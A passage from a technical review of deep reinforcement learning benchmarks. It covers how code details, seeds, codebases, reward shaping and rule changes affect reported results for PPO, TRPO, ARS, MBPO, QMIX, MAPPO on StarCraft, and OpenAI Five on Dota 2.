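3. It starts the networks from orthogonal weight matrices, scaled differently in each layer.
4. It lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks.
5. It clips the scaled rewards to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
6. It rescales each observation to mean 0 and variance 1.
7. It clips the rescaled observations.
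8. It uses the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function between network layers.
9. It limits the overall size of each gradient, the vector that says how to change the weights.

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested all 16 combinations of four PPO code details on Humanoid and Walker2d, and it tuned the learning rate and ran five seeds for each combination. The details were value-function clipping, reward scaling, weight initialisation and a learning rate that falls during training. All but value-function clipping made a significant difference, and PPO needed those three together to reach its highest scores.

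To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the details, they then built the two missing versions, PPO-M (PPO without the additions) and TRPO+ (TRPO with them). They also ran PPO with the additions but without clipping. Each score in the table is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Code-level additions | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
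| TRPO+ | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO-M | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without clipping | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison is between the TRPO and PPO rows, and PPO wins on all three tasks. Like-for-like comparisons give a different picture.

| PPO's lead over TRPO | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions in PPO only | 501 | 470 | 220 |
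| Additions in neither | −56 | 99 | 88 |
| Additions in both | 242 | 47 | −224 |

The share of PPO's lead over TRPO that comes from the additions depends on whether one makes them before or after switching algorithms. Averaged over both orders, the additions account for about 81% of the lead on Walker2d, 84% on Hopper and 131% on Humanoid. The Humanoid figure exceeds 100% because, on average, switching from TRPO's update to PPO's lowered the score there.

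Some of the evidence in the table is weaker than it looks. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of additions on each task for TRPO+ and for PPO without clipping, but they kept OpenAI's configuration for standard PPO, so the search favoured the two new variants. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule for changing its KL limit during training. The comparison between plain TRPO and PPO-M avoids these problems, and PPO-M's lead there is small on two tasks and absent on the third.

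The Humanoid scores are also very low. A robot earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so 806 points is roughly what it would earn by staying up for 160 steps, while standing still for the whole episode would earn 5,000. The ranking on that task therefore mostly reflects how long the robots take to fall.

Clipping did help on Walker2d, where PPO scored 13% less without it, even after the search over additions. PPO also still takes less computation and is easier to program than TRPO, which was part of its original appeal. But the results undercut the claim that clipping explains most of PPO's advantage in score.

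### Seeds, reward scale and codebases

Three years earlier, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, had shown how easily other hidden choices could create an apparent improvement. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms, and a t-test gave a 0.16% chance of such a gap. This was one split of ten runs, so it shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do.

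They also varied the reward scale, a number that multiplies every reward before learning. Several papers had used 0.1 with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single best action for each state. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn in some runs with a scale below 0.01. The effect of the scale was inconsistent across environments, so a scale chosen for one robot was a poor guide for another. The effect also changed when the network's layers were normalised.

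The choice of codebase mattered as much. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO with the same hyperparameters for 2 million steps. The table gives the average of five runs with its standard error, and also includes PPO from OpenAI's Baselines library.

| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original 2015 code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
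| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,790 ± 62 | 2,201 ± 323 |

The paper that introduced PPO had compared it with the Baselines version of TRPO. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored almost 11 times as much as that version but only 14% more than the original TRPO code, a gap smaller than its margin of error. On Hopper, the Baselines versions of PPO and TRPO scored about the same. All the versions ran with the same default hyperparameters, which may have suited some better than others and so caused some of the gaps. A researcher who used any of them as a baseline would have faced the same problem.

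The choice of robot could also reverse a ranking. DDPG came first on HalfCheetah, with 5,037 points to TRPO's 1,255, and last on Hopper, with 1,632 to TRPO's 2,965. The learning curves showed that on Hopper, DDPG had learned only to survive until the time limit. Video replays revealed that agents could earn about 130 points in Swimmer by curling up and flailing without swimming properly. Henderson and colleagues recommended that researchers publish videos of the behaviour alongside the scores.

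### Random search with linear policies

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve these tasks, as a proper baseline for more complicated methods. Their policy multiplies the observations by a table of numbers, M, to get the controls, without a neural network. For Hopper, which has 11 observations and 3 controls, M has 33 entries, whereas a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units, the size Engstrom and colleagues used, has about 5,100 weights.

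Augmented Random Search (ARS) improves M by trial and error:

1. It generates several random tables δ of the same size as M.
2. For each one, it runs an episode with M + νδ and another with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. It moves M towards the changes that raised the total reward and away from those that lowered it, in proportion to the difference.

Mania and colleagues added three refinements. ARS divides each update by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescales the observations as PPO's code does, and can ignore the directions that gave the worst results. The table compares ARS's scores with figures that Mania and colleagues read off graphs in other papers. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a deep method that learns from stored experience and gets extra reward for keeping its actions varied. Ant is a four-legged robot.

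| Task | Training steps | ARS | Deep method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO, about 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO, about 1,900 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO, about 3,500 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC, about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC, about 3,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC, about 11,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC, about 2,500 |

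ARS won four of these seven comparisons and lost badly on HalfCheetah against SAC and on Walker2d against PPO. On Humanoid, its best policies averaged over 11,500 points, the highest reported at the time. On one machine with 48 processors, half of 100 ARS runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes, while TRPO took about a day.

This weakens any argument that a high MuJoCo score shows the power of a neural network, because linear policies with 33 to a few hundred parameters were enough to score well on several of these tasks. Random search is still not a rival to deep learning in general, since a linear policy could hardly play Atari from pixels.

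ARS also relied on environment-specific engineering. Its linear policies took no random actions and kept getting stuck standing still, so Mania and colleagues subtracted the survival bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. They suspected that the bonus was there to help policies that act partly at random, which are always moving. If so, the benchmark's reward favors algorithms that train such policies. An earlier random-search method, Evolution Strategies, needed a different adjustment for Hopper and Swimmer, where its designers divided the range of possible controls into bins to encourage exploration.

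Mania and colleagues also chose hyperparameters separately for each task, using the same three seeds on which they reported the scores above. When they tested ARS on 100 new seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded 20% of the time. Some of the humanoids it trained hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

### Implementations that are not interchangeable

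The differences that Henderson and colleagues had found persisted even as software libraries improved. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. To test this assumption, they trained five popular implementations of PPO with the same hyperparameters on 56 Atari games, running each implementation five times per game.

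OpenAI Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL reached a human-normalised score above 1 in about half of their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Hundal and colleagues suspected serious bugs in the latter two.

The three stronger programs were about equal overall but differed significantly in nine games. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three such games out of 56. The team traced part of the difference to episode length, because Baselines let games run past the 108,000-frame limit that the other two programs used. In Atlantis, Baselines scored 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 million for Stable-Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. With the same limit, Baselines scored 0.85 million. Adding the limit removed the significant differences in three games, but those in the other six remained unexplained. Differences in how the programs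 limited and averaged gradients had no noticeable effect.

They then returned to simulated robots and used the Stable-Baselines3 version of DDPG to repeat three experiments by Islam and colleagues on how to set up the algorithm for HalfCheetah.

| Setting | Original result | Result with other code |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | 400 and 300 units best | 400 and 300 units level with 100 and 100 |
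| Reward scale | No rescaling best | No clear difference |
| Batch size | 128 best | 128 best |

Two of the three conclusions changed. In both cases a clear winner became a tie, which is a weaker change than a reversal. Five runs per setting may also have been too few to detect a real but modest advantage. But the original study had more than 300 citations, and some researchers had built on its recommendations.

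### Two simulators, two rankings

The DeepMind Control Suite, another popular benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, has its own version of Hopper, whose robot has one more joint. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and a fall does not end the episode, so a fallen Hopper earns nothing until step 1,000. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran SAC and two model-based methods on both versions, with 30 seeds each. Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) trains SAC mostly on steps generated by a learned simulator, and Aligned Latent Models (ALM) does something similar with another base algorithm.

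On the Gym Hopper, the model-based methods MBPO and ALM both matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind Hopper, SAC struggled but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Voelcker and colleagues then removed early termination from the Gym version. MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as much as before, so the missing termination can explain only part of the gap between the two Hoppers. Another method, DIAYN, learns a variety of skills without any reward. It learned different ways of moving in the Gym version but only different poses in the DeepMind version, apparently because early termination had been pushing it towards movement.

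Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers seldom justify their choice of benchmark, and that neither of the two Hoppers is representative of the other. A method that its designers present as generally data-efficient should tolerate the differences in body and reward between them, even if these arguably make them different tasks.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, showed that the problem went far beyond Hopper. With identical hyperparameters, MBPO outperformed SAC on six Gym tasks but did no better than an untrained policy on six of 15 DeepMind tasks (their later paper counts seven). ALM failed in a similar way. MBPO had about 1,000 citations by then, but they found only two earlier studies that had tested it on the DeepMind suite.

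None of the 174 hyperparameter settings they tried, in 441 runs, produced consistent learning on the two tasks they searched. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned one, MBPO did not reliably beat SAC. They concluded that the gap was fundamental, but noted that DreamerV3, another model-based method, does very well on the DeepMind suite.

Less than a year later, the same researchers found a repair. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failure to two details of MBPO's learned simulator. The simulator predicts the reward together with the change in the robot's state, and training minimises the total error. On the failing tasks the reward was small compared with the other quantities, so errors in predicting it added little to the total, and the predicted rewards drifted towards zero. Simulated steps made up 95% of the training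 data, so the agent learned that nothing it did would be rewarded. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the simulator's predictions on these tasks much less certain.

The repair rescales every predicted quantity to a common size and predicts the next state directly. Neither change was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven failed tasks and kept its results on all six Gym tasks. The researchers' earlier search through 174 settings could not have found this repair, because none of them controlled how the simulator scaled its targets.

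The agent still failed on the two DeepMind Hopper tasks. The robot has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and the simulator's smooth predictions fit such jumps badly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, the agent matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. Removing a sensor is a fix specific to one robot, and someone would have to devise another for the next.

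### When a code detail is a finding

Many of these details are useful discoveries. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, the additions raised both algorithms' scores on all three tasks. Unrelated methods also rescale inputs or outputs. PPO's code rescales observations, ARS could not learn Humanoid without doing so, and MBPO needed rescaled targets. Rescaling therefore helps a neural network, a linear policy and a learned simulator, which makes it more general than most published algorithms. It also adapts to each robot automatically, since the software computes the averages and variances from the data.

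*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) studies such choices directly. It reports more than 250,000 experiments on five simulated-robot tasks and bases practical recommendations on them. The agent's initial distribution of actions had a surprisingly large effect. Huang and colleagues later documented 37 details needed to reproduce PPO on Atari. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

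On this view, the PPO comparison was flawed because only PPO had the improvements and the paper credited clipping for the result. If Schulman and colleagues had reported the improvements and also given them to TRPO, the improvements would have been a contribution in their own right.

The defence is weaker for settings that were tuned separately for each robot. When Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best settings for PPO without clipping, they found a reward range of −30 to 30 and a gradient size limit of 0.1 for Walker2d, −10 to 10 and 0.5 for Humanoid, and −2.5 to 2.5 and 4 for Hopper. Some of this variation is probably noise from the search, but anyone who wanted the same performance on a new robot would have to search again.

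## Cooperative StarCraft: old methods retuned

Research on teams of agents followed the same pattern as PPO and TRPO. For several years, researchers reported improvements on the QMIX algorithm in small StarCraft battles. When another group implemented QMIX and its successors with the same code details, the improvements disappeared.

### Fourteen small battles

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, SMAC, to replace the one-off test problems that researchers in this field had been inventing, some of which suited the method under test. SMAC uses only the combat from the strategy game StarCraft II. It has 14 battles, called maps, whose names usually list the two armies. In 6h vs 8z, for example, six Hydralisks face eight Zealots.

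Each unit on the learning side has its own agent, which sees only what lies within a distance of 9 and can shoot only at enemies within 6. Hand-written rules in the game control the enemy army. By default the team earns reward for damage, kills and winning, but papers report its win rate, usually over 32 test games. Agents may pool their information during training, but in a test each one must act on its own observations.

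Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change the maps, inputs, frame skip or enemy strength, but left the learning algorithm's settings open. In their first results, QMIX had the highest average win rate but made real progress on only two of the five maps they classed as "super hard".

### How QMIX combines the agents' values

In 5m vs 6m, each of five Marines can move in four directions, stop, or attack one of six enemies. Each Marine therefore has 11 possible actions, and the team has 11⁵, or 161,051, combinations. Comparing them all at every step would be slow, and during testing no single agent sees enough to do it.

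QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each agent a network that estimates the value Q of its own actions. During training, a second network mixes these values with the full state of the battle into one value for the team:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ, state), where raising any Qᵢ never lowers Q_team.

The condition on the right is the monotonicity constraint. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, under this constraint, the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. The five Marines therefore need to compare only 55 values in total, and each can compare its own without the others.

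The constraint also prevents QMIX from solving some tasks. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 12 if both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. For the first agent, A is better than B if its partner plays A and worse otherwise. QMIX needs one ranking of the first agent's actions that holds whatever the partner does, and none exists here. In practice it learns to avoid A and earns 0.

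Several later methods loosened the constraint. QPLEX applies it only to the advantages of actions, WQMIX weakens it further, and LICA drops it. Their designers all reported beating QMIX in SMAC. However, QPLEX and another successor, DOP, beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them but lost to it in a third paper.

### The same tricks for every method

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the code and found that the methods differed in much more than the constraint. QPLEX's mixing network was more than 11 times the size of QMIX's. LICA's published results came from 64 million steps of play, whereas Hu and colleagues used 10 million for every method. They then studied six settings on QMIX itself:

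- The optimiser, which decides how each error changes the network. Replacing the usual RMSProp with Adam raised the win rate on the corridor map by 100 percentage points when several games ran in parallel.
- The learning target. Q(λ) averages targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. It sped up learning, but a high λ of 0.9 hurt.
- The replay memory. Storing 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than storing 20,000.
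- The number of parallel games. For a fixed amount of play, fewer games meant more rounds of learning and better results, but longer training.
- The width of the networks. Going from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z vs 3s6z.
- The exploration period. Reducing the random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h vs 8z, but a period of 1 million steps made learning collapse.

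The table shows QMIX's median win rates on seven of the harder maps with its standard settings, with one retuned group of settings, and with settings tuned separately for each map.

| Map | Standard QMIX | Retuned, shared settings | Retuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor (6 Zealots vs 24 Zerglings) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h vs 8z | 0% | 84% | 93% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 3% | 75% | 93% |
| 27m vs 30m | 56% | 100% | 100% |
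| 8m vs 9m | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m vs 6m | 84% | 90% | 90% |
| MMM2 (mixed armies) | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The objections to per-environment tuning apply most strongly to the last column. The middle column is better evidence because Hu and colleagues chose the shared settings on only two maps, 5m vs 6m and 3s5z vs 3s6z. However, they kept the longer exploration period for one other map, 6h vs 8z.

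They ran the same search for QMIX's rivals. The averages below are calculated from their win rates on nine hard and super-hard maps. VDN, an older method, adds up the agents' values, a stricter rule than QMIX's. Qatten is a variant of QMIX with a similar constraint.

| Method | Constraint | Average, nine maps | Average without 3s5z vs 3s6z |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | strictest | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| QMIX | strong | 94.3% | 96.8% |
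| Qatten | strong | 92.7% | 96.5% |
| QPLEX | looser | 91.9% | 94.9% |
| WQMIX | looser still | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| LICA | none | 24.1% | 27.1% |

No method that loosened QMIX's constraint beat QMIX on average, so the results do not support the claim that loosening it helps in SMAC. Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms all its variants, but most of its lead comes from one of the two maps they tuned on. Without that map, QMIX is level with Qatten and with VDN's plain sum.

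LICA's low score also needs a caveat, because Hu and colleagues equalised the methods by shrinking one of its networks to about a seventy-sixth of its original size and cutting its play to less than a sixth. LICA may well need the larger network and the longer play, so the score shows only that it does badly under the conditions that suit the other methods.

They also tested the constraint in two methods that can run with or without it, one of them their own. Both learned faster with it. They attribute this to SMAC's default reward, which is mostly for damage and kills and divides neatly among the units, so the team's value is close to a sum of individual values. The theoretical objection to QMIX still holds in games like the one with A, B and C, but the designer's choice of reward matters there as well. When Hu and colleagues changed the −12 to −0.5, which leaves the best joint action the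 same, QMIX found that action.

### PPO with inputs made for StarCraft

Around the same time, PPO also proved to be an underrated baseline. Researchers had mostly avoided it for teams because they thought it needed too much gameplay to learn. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested two versions. In IPPO, the value network sees only what one agent sees. In MAPPO, the value network also sees the whole battle during training. They searched over as many settings for QMIX as for PPO.

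| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 100.0% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| 6h vs 8z | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 84.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| 27m vs 30m | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |
| 5m vs 6m | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| MMM2 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 87.5% |

PPO was at least as good as QMIX on nearly every map, but it sometimes needed more training than competing methods. When limited to the smaller training budget used for the newer method RODE, MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) won 51.6% of games on the MMM2 map, while RODE won 89.8%.

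In their abstract, Yu and colleagues wrote that PPO did this "without any domain-specific algorithmic modifications or architectures". This is true of the algorithm but not of its inputs. SMAC's description of the whole battle leaves out facts about the individual agent, such as which enemies it can attack. They added the agent's own observations and deleted the duplicate features, which requires knowing what each SMAC feature means. For a dead unit, they replaced the value network's input with zeros and the unit's number, since the usual input produced poor value estimates. They also made 15 training passes over each batch of data on easy maps and 5 or 10 on hard ones.

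IPPO's results are the best support for Yu and colleagues' claim. IPPO doesn't use the hand-made description of the battle, and SMAC already blanks out a dead unit's own observation. It still came within 4 points of MAPPO on every map in the table except 27m vs 30m. The special inputs therefore explain little of PPO's success, though they helped on that map. Sharing one set of networks among all the agents, a more general technique, mattered more. When Yu and colleagues gave each agent its own networks, MAPPO fell from 90.6% to 13.0% on MMM2. They also used sharing for the baselines.

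Their tuned QMIX won 9.4% of games on the 6h vs 8z map, while the QMIX of Hu and colleagues won 84% with shared settings. Even when every algorithm gets an equal search, the results depend on which settings the search includes. Some of the gap could also come from the game itself, because Blizzard updates StarCraft II. Hu and colleagues used version 4.10 and warned that their win rates are not directly comparable with those of earlier papers, which used 4.6. A win rate copied from an older paper is therefore not a safe baseline, even on a map with the same name.

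### Winning without looking

By 2022 the best methods won nearly every game on most maps. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked how much of this success depended on agents reacting to the battle. Each SMAC map always starts with the same units in the same places, and the enemy follows a script. Memorised actions might therefore be enough to win, as they sometimes were in Atari.

They trained MAPPO agents that could see only their own number and the time step, then trained QMIX agents the same way on the maps that MAPPO had not completely solved. These open-loop agents did much worse overall than agents with normal observations, but the MAPPO agents did equally well on four maps, including 3s5z and 1c3s5z, and often won on others, such as 27m vs 30m. The QMIX agents did well on MMM2, a super-hard map. The only maps where both methods failed were corridor, 6h vs 8z, 3s5z vs 3s6z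 and 5m vs 6m. Standard QMIX had scored 0% to 3% on the first three.

SMACv2, their replacement, makes three changes:

1. The software draws each team at random from three unit types before every episode.
2. It also draws the starting positions. Either the two armies mirror each other across the map, or the enemy surrounds the learning side.
3. Units see and shoot as far as they do in StarCraft II, instead of all having the same ranges, except that very short attack ranges go up to 2.

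In SMACv2, an agent no longer knows its unit type or starting position in advance, so no single action sequence fits every battle. Open-loop agents failed on every map. Ellis and colleagues also measured how much the error in predicting QMIX's team value grew when they hid everything but the time step. It grew by at most 7% of the average value on the SMAC maps they tested, and by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps.

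The new maps changed the ranking again. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, mainly on two maps. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically, and QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps. These results come from three seeds and 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped.

### Rankings in 2025 and 2026

Randomised starts fix the problem of memorised actions, but perhaps not the lack of hidden information. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested IPPO and MAPPO on SMAX, a re-implementation with maps in the styles of both SMAC and SMACv2. Agents with memory beat agents without it on all 12 maps, compared with 43% of the 37 tasks in the whole study. This suggests that StarCraft battles are harder than most cooperative benchmarks to solve by reacting only to current observations, although agents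 can also use memory to keep track of time. One agent's private information helped to predict a teammate's actions in six of the nine SMAC-style maps and two of the three SMACv2-style maps, the same proportion. With only three maps of the newer style, this is weak evidence that the redesign failed to fix the lack of hidden information.

SMAC also fixes the enemy's script. *MARPO* (2025) attributes overfitting in SMAC to the benchmark's limited range of opponents and tests on SMAC-Hard, where the enemy switches at random between several scripts.

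Results also depend heavily on the default reward. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) reports that with sparse rewards, IPPO won no games on 3m, 2s3z or 6h vs 8z. Yu and colleagues' IPPO, trained on the default reward, had won 100%, 100% and 84.4% of games on those maps. On SMACv2, MAPPO did best with five agents and the paper's own goal-reaching method with ten.

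The claim against the monotonicity constraint has also returned. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, removed the constraint from QMIX and reported clear wins over QMIX and QPLEX on corridor, 3s vs 5z and 3s5z vs 3s6z. In support, it proves that in a simplified one-step game, agents that mostly pick their best-looking action drift away from solutions in which their individual choices disagree with the team's best one. However, the method tested on these maps also used a different learning target and an exploration bonus, Random Network Distillation, so the comparison does not show that removing the constraint caused the gain. The retuned QMIX of 2021 had already reached 100% on two of the three maps.

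Cooperative StarCraft methods have no settled ranking. QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO remain strong baselines, and the methods that now beat them do so mostly in experiments run by their own designers. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks its new method first on both SMAC and SMACv2, and finds that the rival method PPO-Mix does well on SMACv2 but sometimes fails on the older SMAC maps.

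Map names can also mislead. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) lists its results under old SMAC names such as 8m and MMM2, but its battles use SMACv2's random starting positions, so its MMM2 win rates are for a different task from those on the MMM2 of 2021.

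## Shaped rewards, altered rules and curricula: Dota 2 and Minecraft

In SMAC, IPPO depended on the extra rewards for damage and kills. Dota 2 matches and Minecraft sessions last much longer than SMAC's battles, and researchers training agents on them relied even more on extra rewards. They also changed some of the rules and controlled which situations the agents practised on. This work produced two of the field's best-known results. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, and DreamerV3 collected diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch", a result published in *Nature* in 2025.

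### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Reward shaping can teach an agent a different task from the one its designer intended. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles and collected the reward on every lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a similar example, in which a robot soccer player rewarded for touching the ball can earn more from repeated touches than from scoring.

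Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of bonus that rules out such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

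[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

In the sum, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot affect. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero. Likewise, from any other state s, the bonuses lower the value of every action by Φ(s), so the actions keep their order and the best policy stays the same.

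For the bicycle, suppose a far point has potential 0, a near point has potential 10, and γ is 0.9. The reward for riding in is 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The reward for riding back out is 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later, so the lap earns nothing. If the designer gives a reward of 9 for riding in and no penalty for riding out, endless laps earn a total discounted reward of 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47. An agent at the near point would then keep riding laps instead of going to a goal with a reward of 40.

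Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by identifying every change that preserves the best policies in a given task.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, so a poor choice of Φ can still slow learning. For several common algorithms, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner's value estimates at Φ. The designer's knowledge is then a first guess that experience can correct. Someone still has to write Φ for each new environment, so this is environment-specific engineering, but it is relatively safe.

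According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications in robotics have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee. In the paper's tests on a simulated running humanoid, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally but were easier to tune, because the results depended much less on the size of the bonus.

### OpenAI Five's reward

Dota 2 is a computer game between two teams of five. Each player controls a hero and earns gold and experience by killing enemy units. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the enemy's base. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five with PPO and self-play, in which the agent plays against current and earlier copies of itself. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute match.

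A mistake in the opening minutes may therefore come thousands of decisions before the defeat it causes. To give earlier feedback, the team rewarded events that human players generally consider good. They set the reward weights at the start of the project using their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. The table lists the main weights.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
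|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | One hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | One hero |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | One hero |
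| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 | One hero |

The penalty for killing an enemy only offsets part of the gold and experience that the kill also earns.

The team then subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own, because whatever helps one team hurts the other. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each 10 minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise dominate learning. Winning gives a team 25 points in total, as much as one hero would earn from about 4,200 gold at the start of a match. After 40 minutes, the other rewards have shrunk to 13% of their original size, so a hero would need about 32,000 gold to earn 25 points.

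The third adjustment, which they called team spirit, sets how far heroes share their rewards. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn none. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and each of the others 0.6. At τ = 1, all five receive 2. Full sharing matches the real aim of the game, but it makes it hard for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped. OpenAI Five's training therefore started at 0.3 and rose to 1. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 worked best at the very start, and values around 0.5 soon overtook it.

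Berner and colleagues modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply. A hero earns reward for gaining gold, for example, but gives none back when it later loses that gold. The best policy for the shaped reward may therefore differ from the best policy for winning, and an accident suggests that the two did differ. A team member replaced 128 of the agent's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original while earning about the same shaped reward. The team believes that training missed this improvement because it barely changed the reward.

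### Training on wins and losses alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent at small scale, rewarding it only for winning or losing. Because this feedback came only at the end of a match, they lengthened the agent's planning horizon from 180 seconds to an hour.

They measured its skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. Random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scored 254. The agent trained on wins and losses reached 155, so it consistently beat the hand-written program. It learned much more slowly than the agent with the shaped reward, and it played the opening less well than the later team fights.

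The result surprised the team, who had considered the extra rewards important for successful training. It shows that an agent can learn to play Dota 2 competently without them. But 155 is about 100 points below the version that beat the champions, and nobody extended the run to see whether it would close the gap. The shaped reward saved a lot of computation, and the final result may have depended on it.

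### The version of Dota 2 that it played

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2. It supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The team also removed four items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting those items would have complicated the agent's controls.

The hero restriction may have mattered less than it seems. Early in training, an agent learning with 80 heroes took only about 20% longer to reach a given skill level than one learning with 17. Berner and colleagues caution that the slowdown might grow later in training, when an agent would need to know each hero well.

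Hand-written rules made several decisions for the agent:

- the order in which a hero improved its abilities
- which items it bought
- which items it kept ready for use
- the movements of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop

The team said they left these scripts in place because the agent had become superhuman without learning those skills. When they gave the agent control of "buyback", which lets a dead hero pay to return immediately, it initially used the action worse than the script had, and the rest of its play suffered. They solved this by gradually increasing the share of training games in which the agent had this control.

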